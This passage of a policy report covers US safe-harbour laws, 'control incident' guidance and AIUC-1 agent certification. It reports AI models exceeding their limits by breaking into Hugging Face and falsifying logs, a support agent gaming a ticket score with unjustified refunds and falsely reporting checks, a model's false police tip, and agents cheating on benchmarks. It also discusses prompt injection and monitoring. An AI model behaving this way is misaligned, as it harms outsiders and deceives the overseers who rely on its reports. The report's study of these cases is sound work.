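| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Requires no framework |

Iowa calculates the minimum investment by multiplying the possible damage from a breach by its probability. A firm with a 5% chance of a $2 million breach has to invest at least $100,000. An online shop could estimate the cost of a breach fairly well, but it would have little basis for estimating the probability that someone will hijack its agent.

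### Texas's credit for AI frameworks

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. It bans private firms from developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the firm 60 days to correct the violation. The penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is between $80,000 and $200,000.

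Under the AI act, a firm is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count, but ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 probably would not, because they cover security in general. A firm that fitted its agent into its existing security programme might therefore earn credit under SB 2610 but not under the AI act.

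The credit also matters less because a firm that discovers a violation through red teaming or a complaint gets the same protection without following any framework. Because the bans depend on intent, the firm would have to discover something that someone there did on purpose. This could happen in a large company, where managers may not know what one team has built, but it has little to do with agents that misbehave unexpectedly.

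### Colorado's repealed safe harbour

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required firms to manage the risk of discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It included a safe harbour for firms that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement.

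On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which has no safe harbour for following a framework. It drops the risk management duties that the frameworks would have helped firms meet. Firms must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing or loans. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the technology's role and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Complying with the law is explicitly no defence under any other law. Until 2030, firms generally get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected.

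Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November. The attorney general's office says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants firms to have at least twelve months to comply, and it wants rules that work better with existing compliance regimes.

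### The three failures as lawsuits

Suppose the shop is in Ohio and customers sue it for negligence over the leak caused by the injection. The agent had permission to open their accounts, but the outsider who received the data did not, so a court would probably find unauthorised access and acquisition. Ohio's definition of a breach also requires a material risk of identity theft or fraud, which the leak might not have created if it exposed only order histories. The shop would then lose its statutory defence, although the customers would also struggle to prove any loss.

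The shop must then prove that it complied with its own programme. If the programme required least privilege but the agent could open every account, the defence would probably fail. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that Utah requires only that a firm "reasonably complies" with its programme, which may be more forgiving. But Utah withholds the defence from a firm that had actual notice of a threat and did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time. A researcher's report that hidden instructions worked on the agent would probably count as notice. The shop could still record its concerns about prompt injection in its own risk assessment without losing the defence, because that assessment would not count as notice.

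A successful Ohio defence would not end every claim. Customers could still sue for breach of contract if the shop had promised to keep their data private. The defence also covers only claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, and an online shop has customers elsewhere. Wilson Elser notes that California lets affected people claim $100 to $750 per violation. If that law applied to the shop, a leak affecting 500 Californians could cost it $50,000 to $375,000. In Texas, a qualifying shop would avoid punitive damages but still pay for its customers' losses.

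The unsanctioned refunds hurt the shop, so the shop would be the one to sue. It would probably sue the agent's vendor, claiming that the agent did not perform as the contract promised. Ohio's defence would not help the vendor, because it covers only tort claims over data breaches. It would not cover a negligence claim either, because no data leaked. Against a negligence claim, the vendor could offer its ISO certificate as evidence of reasonable care, as any defendant could without a safe harbour. Its better argument would be that the shop chose the $200 limit and the ticket score. With $6,000 at stake, the dispute might not be worth a lawyer's fees.

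A customer who lost money because of the false report could sue the firm. Suppose the agent refused a valid refund and falsely told the customer that it had checked the purchase records. The customer could claim breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone relied on. Misrepresentation is a tort, but the harm did not come from a data breach, so neither Ohio's defence nor Texas's limit on damages would apply. The Texas AI act would not help the firm either, because it gives private parties no right to sue and therefore includes no defence to private lawsuits.

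False notes could also weaken the shop's defence in the lawsuit over the leak. If the shop relied on the agent's records to prove that it verified customers' identities, the plaintiffs could use the tool logs to show that some checks never happened.

Colorado's law does not regulate decisions about retail refunds, so it would not normally cover the original support agent. It would cover the version that assesses customers for instalment plans. A rejected applicant could ask for a review by a person who considers the available primary evidence, such as income records, and does not default to the agent's output.

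### Arguments for and against safe harbours

Supporters argue that rewards can improve security where vague duties have not. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) describe how businesses and policymakers have long struggled to define "reasonable" cybersecurity. A named framework gives a firm a definite target to work towards and budget for. Curtiss (2026), in *Carrot Beats Stick*, argues for reform through safe harbour incentives, with particular attention to healthcare. Tony Sager of CIS called the state laws "a promising model" in Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick?*, though CIS publishes one of the frameworks the laws reward.

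The case for these laws is probably strongest for small firms, which rarely have a security specialist to decide what is reasonable. The sponsor of SB 2610 told the Texas Legislature that the bill would reduce the burden on small businesses and help them compete with larger ones. Small firms also have more reason to worry about lawsuits now. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025), plaintiffs' lawyers have begun suing small and midsize businesses even over breaches that affected relatively few people.

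One objection is that a list written into law can preserve outdated standards. The one-year rule requires firms to keep up with revisions to the listed frameworks, but Ohio's legislature would have to amend the list to add a framework for agents. Both Ohio and Texas still refer to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework by the title it had before version 2.0, even though Texas passed its law more than a year after NIST changed the name. A court would probably accept the new version.

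These laws may also reward paperwork. A firm can write a programme that closely follows ISO/IEC 27001 and still formally accept its largest risks. Ohio partly guards against this by requiring the firm to comply with its programme and design it to protect against anticipated threats. But plaintiffs would need evidence from well beyond the documents to show that a programme was weak. If the defence succeeds, the people whose data leaked may have to bear their own losses, even if better security would have prevented them.

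A further problem for agents is that the defence covers only breach lawsuits. A shop with $10,000 to spend could improve its access controls or pay someone to check its agent's refunds against its policy. Both are sensible, but the law gives the shop an extra reason to choose access controls. A legislature could extend the defence to other harms caused by agents, but it would first need a framework that addressed them. Otherwise, firms could gain protection from claims over refunds and false reports by following controls designed mainly to stop intruders.

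It is hard to tell how much difference these laws make in practice. No reported court decision appears to have settled what "reasonably conforms" means in Ohio, although the law has been in force since November 2018. No published empirical study appears to have tested whether safe harbours reduce breaches or lead firms to spend more on security. When Ohio's law was new, Chartable's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, the description of a podcast about it, listed several open questions, including whether the standards are protective enough.

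The closest evidence is about breach notification laws rather than safe harbours. These laws, which all 50 states passed between 2003 and 2018, require firms to tell people about breaches and were also meant to give firms a reason to improve their security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* used the states' different adoption dates to separate the laws' effects from national trends, and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Safe harbours offer a reward rather than the threat of bad publicity, so they might work better, but supporters don't yet have data showing that they do.

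## Agents that entered outside systems in 2026 and the US definition of a control incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do after AI models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Breach notification laws address the reverse case, in which someone breaks into a firm's own systems. Similar cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta also became public. In October, three US agencies responded with voluntary guidance that introduced the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to.

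### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system gained unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

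On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders in Hugging Face's systems were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to test how well they could hack, and they entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It was notifying the owners of the services directly, and had found nothing else as serious as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

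By then Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its first statement. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish more. OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked two AI research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that the nonprofits' review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. The reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the quality of its investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation.

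*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days of OpenAI. In both companies' cases, AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier case, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

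The public record is probably incomplete. CyberScoop writes that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar cases may have occurred over the summer. That estimate is a guess, but nobody outside the companies can rule it out because developers mostly chose what to disclose.

### What kind of incident it was for OpenAI

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act defines an incident in two parts, the first covering harm to information or systems and the second covering violations of law or policy. The Act also creates a duty to notify CISA, but CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain that this duty falls on federal civilian agencies, including for systems that contractors manage on their behalf. OpenAI and Hugging Face could use the definition's terms, but it placed no obligation on them.

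The intrusion clearly meets the first part of the definition for Hugging Face, because an intruder read its internal data without authority. Hugging Face could have filed the same report if the intruder had been human.

OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions on its own network, so OpenAI could record an incident in which it was the victim of its own software. That record would be accurate but would omit the most serious harm, which happened at another company. The second part of the definition fits better, since an agent can violate its operator's security policy by attacking an outsider. However, many security policies address what employees and intruders may do, and a firm whose policy did not mention agents would have to argue that it covered them anyway. "Violation of law" is also hard to apply, because hacking laws generally require intent and nobody at OpenAI appears to have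 intended its models to enter Hugging Face.

A firm's response plan might not fit either, because such plans usually assume that the firm is defending its own systems against an outsider. OpenAI had to investigate its own product, and to find and notify strangers whose accounts the product had used.

### The definition of a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. They add that some of it may apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The guidance has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

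Under the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

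"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The agencies count actions that result from prompt injection, or from a deliberately backdoored model, as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This is an odd use of the word, because a business whose agent leaked data on an attacker's orders would probably not say that it had instructed the agent. The exclusion is still sensible, because security teams already have procedures for attacks, and the new term is most useful for the cases those procedures miss.

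A firm must know the cause of an incident to apply the exclusion, and finding it may take days. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know whether an attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards broken or a model that anyone can download. A firm whose own agent misbehaves may have to search a lot of text to rule out a hidden instruction. Some cases will also have mixed causes. If an attacker tells an agent to open one account and the agent opens a hundred, investigators will have to decide how much of that the attacker directed.

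In a footnote, the agencies compare the new definition with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. They identify a control incident by its cause, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by what it affected, such as a database. One event can be both, but the agencies state that the two types are "not coextensive". Their examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain include agents that move physical machinery, contact outside parties or carry out financial transactions without authorisation. Chu stretches "integrity" to cover such cases when classifying attacks on agents, but the agencies created a second category. An auditor therefore does not have to decide whether an unauthorised but accurately recorded payment damaged anything.

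In July, a control incident at OpenAI caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within a test, so attacking a real company went beyond the task. The definition includes implicit limits, so it covers the attack even if OpenAI never wrote down a rule against it.

### Where the Cybersecurity Framework gives out

The agencies present their practices as an extension of existing security work, and label most of the items on preparation with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Some items instead cite SP 800-61r3, NIST's guide to cybersecurity incident response. The table shows seven of the items.

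| Item | What the agencies recommend | Reference | What the CSF code covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Limit an agent's access to what its task needs | PR.AA-05 | Managing access permissions, including least privilege |
| 1.3 | Tell the agent its task and the limits on it | None | |
| 1.6 | Adopt a policy on how to respond to defined scenarios | SP 800-61r3 only | |
| 1.8 | Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06 | Assessing risks and choosing responses |
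| 2.1 | Set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses | ID.RA-06, RS.MA-03, SP 800-61r3 | Choosing responses to risks, and ranking incidents |
| 2.2 | Run drills | ID.IM-02 | Improving security through tests and exercises |
| 2.3 | Give affected outsiders a way to report incidents | SP 800-61r3 only | |

The framework works well where an agent resembles something that security teams already manage. Teams limit an agent's access as they would an employee's. They can also plan for its ability to find weaknesses as they would for an attacker's, although the agent starts inside the firm's systems with the firm's permission.

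Item 1.3 is the only one of the ten items on technical controls with neither a code nor a reference to SP 800-61r3. The agencies don't explain why. It could be an oversight, but the CSF has no obvious place for the item. The nearest CSF outcomes are about training staff, and conventional systems such as databases don't need to be told their purpose. An instruction is also a weak safeguard, since Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's code freeze.

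Clear instructions are still important under the new definition, because an investigator can't show that an action was uninstructed, or that it broke the limits of a task, without knowing what the instructions and limits were. An auditor could check that a firm had written them down and kept each version, using the kind of evidence that audits already collect for other purposes.

A code such as RS.MA-03 can also make a practice look more settled than it is. RS.MA-03 covers categorising and prioritising incidents, which organisations have long done for stolen data and failed servers. But the agencies list severity scores for control incidents as future work, so two firms could rate the same event very differently.

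The agencies also give reporting more weight than the CSF does. In the CSF, communication about an incident is part of responding to it, but the agencies make reporting a separate stage with three of the ten practices. These three, all voluntary, are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

NIST may build some of this into its main guidance. In November it published a report on managing AI incidents, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The workshop was held in May, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure. NIST's areas for future work include updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of AI developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities would help a deployer such as the shop, which now has to guess how much of a guide written for AI laboratories applies to it.

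### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

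- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
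- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California's duty to report applies regardless of a developer's revenue, so it covers more companies, but they generally have 15 days to report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with the Illinois law. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning within 24 hours.

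At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office testified that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

This is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is more debatable. The law exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The state would still have had to find that the deception showed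 a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a company making that judgement about itself has an incentive to conclude that it did not.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin notes that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to a law it had once opposed. Its proposed trigger is conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it is much narrower than the federal agencies' definition. For example, it would not cover an agent that made unauthorised payments without bypassing anyone's security.

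The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require reports of a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and a loss of control. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this duty would not cover events during red teaming or "other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of why the bill was needed, but the draft would not have required OpenAI to report it. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

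The October practices could also gain legal force through SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated document then complies with SB 53's reporting rules if it meets that document's standards, and violates SB 53 if it does not. European law treats recognised standards in a similar way. The October practices are a possible candidate because they include notifying the government. However, a designated document must also be intended to address catastrophic risk, and most control incidents are far less severe than that.

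### Criticism of the practices and the laws

The most direct complaint about the practices is that they neglect victims. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the victims "dangerously exposed". Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps organisations detect and respond to break-ins, and so has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more protection.

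The complaint still has some merit. The agencies recommend that developers set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them after an incident. But they address this advice to the organisation whose agent caused the harm, and a victim may not know which organisation that is. Hugging Face published its disclosure and called in law enforcement before it learned that OpenAI was responsible. Safeguards on commercial AI models also blocked its analysis of the attack records, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead, but a smaller company might not have been able to run such a model.

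SB 53 does little more for victims. Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident, including a company in Hugging Face's position, but the same high threshold applies. The law also exempts developers' reports from public records requests. The state will publish an annual summary from January 2027, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so a victim could not use it to learn whose agent had entered its systems.

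The agencies recommend independent auditors and evaluators, but other critics, cited by CyberScoop, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too much on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. They ask why the companies don't use established security firms. OpenAI did use one, CrowdStrike, so the limits on what reviewers may examine seem more important than the reviewers' size. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that METR and Redwood had done a good job but that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. The report could not have examined those failures in much depth under the terms OpenAI had set.

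Some Californians think the state chose the wrong law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He was running for Congress when he made this argument. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. According to an earlier Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law affect AI governance across the US and abroad.

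### The three failures under each definition

The definitions sort the support agent's failures quite differently.

| Failure | Federal cybersecurity incident | Control incident | Critical safety incident (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected leak | Yes | No, because an attacker directed it | No |
| Unsanctioned refunds | Unclear | Yes, if $6,000 is significant | No |
| False report | Arguably | Only if significant | No |

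In the last column, SB 53 places no duty on the shop because it did not develop a frontier model, and the RAISE Act's duty falls only on large developers. The company that developed the agent's model might be covered, but none of the three failures comes close to California's threshold.

The injected leak is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, not a control incident, even though the agent did something its operator would never have allowed. If the stolen information was sensitive enough, state breach notification laws would also require the shop to tell its customers. A shop that counted only control incidents would not count its most serious security failure.

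The unsanctioned refunds fit the new definition better than they fit any other official category. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples, and the shop had told the agent to refund only faulty goods. A written policy counts as a limit even if software doesn't enforce it, so it doesn't matter that the payment software would have let the refunds through. It is less certain whether $6,000 is "significant", because the sum is trivial for a large retailer but painful for a small shop, and the agencies have not yet published a severity scale that would settle the question.

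The result also depends on the customers. If an honest customer asks for a refund that the policy does not allow, the agent's decision to pay is uninstructed, because the customer is neither the agent's operator nor an adversary. If the customer lies about a fault to get the money, the shop could reasonably treat the customer as an adversarial source and the refund as instructed. Two identical payments could therefore belong in different categories, and the payment log would not distinguish them.

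The shop could record the problem earlier, as a near-miss. Suppose a manager tests the agent on invented tickets before launch and sees it refund goods that were not faulty. The shop has lost no money, but a control incident is now reasonably foreseeable. If the shop logged the test as a near-miss and investigated, it would probably discover the effect of scoring the agent on closed tickets before it lost anything.

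The false report is the hardest to classify. Nobody instructed the agent to make it, and it could compromise human oversight if managers relied on the agent's notes to check its work. One false note would probably not be significant, but hundreds might be. Whether the report meets the federal definition again depends on how broadly the shop reads "integrity". To learn how many notes were false, the shop would have to compare them with the system's logs, as the six agencies' May guidance advises.

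## AIUC-1, a certificate written for AI agents

The federal definition of a control incident covers agents that misbehave without an attacker, but it applies only after a failure or near miss. A buyer who wants evidence before signing a contract can look for an AIUC-1 certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, publishes the voluntary standard. The certificate works much like a security certificate, but its tests cover some kinds of bad behaviour as well as resistance to attack.

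### Who writes the standard and what it covers

AIUC developed the standard with MITRE (a US non-profit research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it. A consortium of security executives supports the standard. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, counted more than 60 members in the consortium, and Sensiba counts more than 250. However, arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a website about software quality, cautions that one small company drives the whole initiative.

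The January 2026 version has 49 controls in six areas, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the details may change.

| Area | Example of what a vendor must address |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limiting the data an agent collects |
| Security | Unauthorised access and attacks on the agent |
| Safety | Harmful outputs |
| Reliability | Made-up statements and unsafe tool calls |
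| Accountability | Logs, plans for failures, and telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Society | Misuse of the agent for cyber-attacks or to cause a catastrophe |

The first two areas and the logs would look familiar to anyone who has prepared for an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. Safety and reliability are further from traditional security because an agent can fail at either without being attacked. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, some requirements are compulsory and others optional, so a buyer should ask which optional ones a vendor left out.

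### Audits, tests and insurance

A vendor first hires an accredited auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the audit as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, much like other certification audits. Sensiba adds that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC does the technical testing, running thousands of adversarial prompts against the agent before issuing a certificate.

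The certificate lasts a year, with outside tests every quarter, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium. Quarterly tests are less likely than a yearly audit to miss an update to the agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a firm with AI governance already in place could get certified in five to ten weeks.

The scheme is growing. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which created SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. Two weeks later BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said it was the first "agentic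 financial operations platform" to earn the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

The main difference between AIUC-1 and other certificates is insurance, and ISO certificates offer nothing comparable. A vendor can pair its AIUC-1 certificate with insurance written for AI risks, according to Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026), and PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that the insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London market. If a certified agent causes a loss that the policy covers, the insurer pays for it.

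As with ISO certificates, the vendor has considerable say over the audit's scope, including which tools, data flows and settings it covers. If the audit covered an agent that only answers questions, the shop would learn little from the certificate about the same agent with access to a payment system.

### Two requirements in detail

Requirement D003 covers unsafe tool calls. A call can be unsafe because it takes an unauthorised action, reaches restricted information or makes a decision outside the agent's intended scope. The first two are familiar security problems of least privilege, so an auditor can check them by inspecting the support agent's access settings and trying a refund of $201. CompliancePoint adds that an outside party must test the agent's tool calls at least every three months.

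The third kind of unsafe call is harder to check because the intended scope may exist only in writing. A $150 refund for goods that were not faulty is within the agent's permissions but arguably outside its scope. A tester has to send the agent invented tickets and compare each refund with the shop's policy.

Requirement D001 covers hallucinated outputs, which are statements that a model makes up and presents as fact. It has no close equivalent in a security catalogue. The vendor could meet D001 partly through design, for example by letting the agent mention a delivery date only when a database lookup has returned one. A tester could then ask about orders that do not exist and count the invented answers.

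Such a test produces a rate, whereas a payment limit either works or fails. The tester also needs to know the right answer to every question, which is easy for order numbers but hard for advice on whether a product suits a customer.

A made-up statement can also be an action that affects outsiders. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, while carrying out example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about a killing to the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. The model's instructions banned several kinds of action, such as making purchases, but did not mention submitting forms, so a certifier that tested only the listed prohibitions would have missed this behavior.

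### How a named risk becomes a grade

An auditor needs a procedure for turning a phrase such as "prevent leaks of personal data" into a result. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) demonstrates one using published results for GPT-4-0314 from DecodingTrust, a public set of tests. The model dates from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The test placed people's email addresses in the model's input and measured how often the model revealed them. The model never did so without an example to follow, but it revealed addresses in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model disclosing an address, and in 84% after seeing three.

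Galdon Clavell and colleagues convert each rate into a severity score from 0 to 5. The three results score 1, 4 and 5, and the worst score sets the grade, so the grade is E, the lowest. They also label the failure "systemic" because at least two results scored 3 or higher. Averaging the three rates would have given 45% and hidden both the model's good behaviour without pressure and its sharp decline under slight pressure.

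The thresholds depend on judgement. The worst severity rating applies at a 60% rate when a model reveals data that a user typed in, but at 30% when it reveals personal data memorised in training, because the user may not know that the model holds that data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these thresholds a first attempt. They publish them for this example but keep the others private, so a firm with a poor grade on another risk could not check how strict its auditor had been.

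All three authors disclose that they work for Eticas, which sells AI audits. This interest is relevant to their argument that the best-known frameworks need supplementing with tests of a system's behaviour, although that argument also fits the gaps in ISO/IEC 42001.

They also map their taxonomy's 70 risks to 18 outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. They find that the binding frameworks all date from before agents became common or while agents were emerging. The EU AI Act only weakly matches their category for agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't match it at all. They conclude that only IBM's AI Risk Atlas and frameworks written for agents, such as AIUC-1, cover this category directly. But their table also shows a strong match with AIR 2024, an academic catalogue of risks taken from laws and company policies.

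A framework can apply to agents without mentioning them. For example, an old ISO/IEC 27001 control, separating test and live databases, would have prevented the Replit deletion. So the mapping is better evidence that binding frameworks lack tests for agents than that they offer no protection.

AIUC-1 only partly tests behaviour. Galdon Clavell and colleagues class it with SOC 2 as mainly examining an organisation's controls, though they accept that its technical testing goes further than ISO/IEC 42001. Their own demonstration is similarly limited, as they show the full procedure working on privacy and bias but not on agents' actions.

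### Measuring misbehaviour without an attacker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Among 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Nobody attacks the agent in these tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The task was complete by one measure, just as a support ticket is complete when an agent closes it with an unjustified refund.

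The benchmark is useful to buyers because a model that resists attacks can still misbehave when no one is attacking it. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, yet Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A shop that compared only the security results could easily choose a model more likely to cause the unsanctioned refunds.

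The figures have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The benchmark also does not measure how often agents cheat in real work, since its scenarios give them an opportunity to cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, about a fifth of them rated significant or severe. The reports are unverified and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate either, but they could help a certifier decide what to test.

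It is also hard to tell whether an agent cheated. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on people or language models to judge this, and that both can be wrong. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, and software can detect when an agent uses one. The vendor could similarly include tickets for goods that plainly work and count any refund as cheating.

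### What the pass mark should be

A certificate needs a threshold as well as a test. Suppose AIUC-1 allowed an agent to make unjustified refunds in 1% of cases. If a shop's agent issued 10,000 refunds a year and 40 were unjustified, its rate would be 0.4%. The agent would pass, but the shop would still lose $6,000 a year on those 40 refunds.

Many shops would accept that loss because paying people to check every refund would cost more, but few would accept an agent that sent someone's data to the wrong person in 1% of 10,000 tickets, or 100 times. The pass mark should depend on the harm a failure causes and whether anyone can reverse it. For the most serious harms, a fixed limit outside the model is better than any tolerated failure rate.

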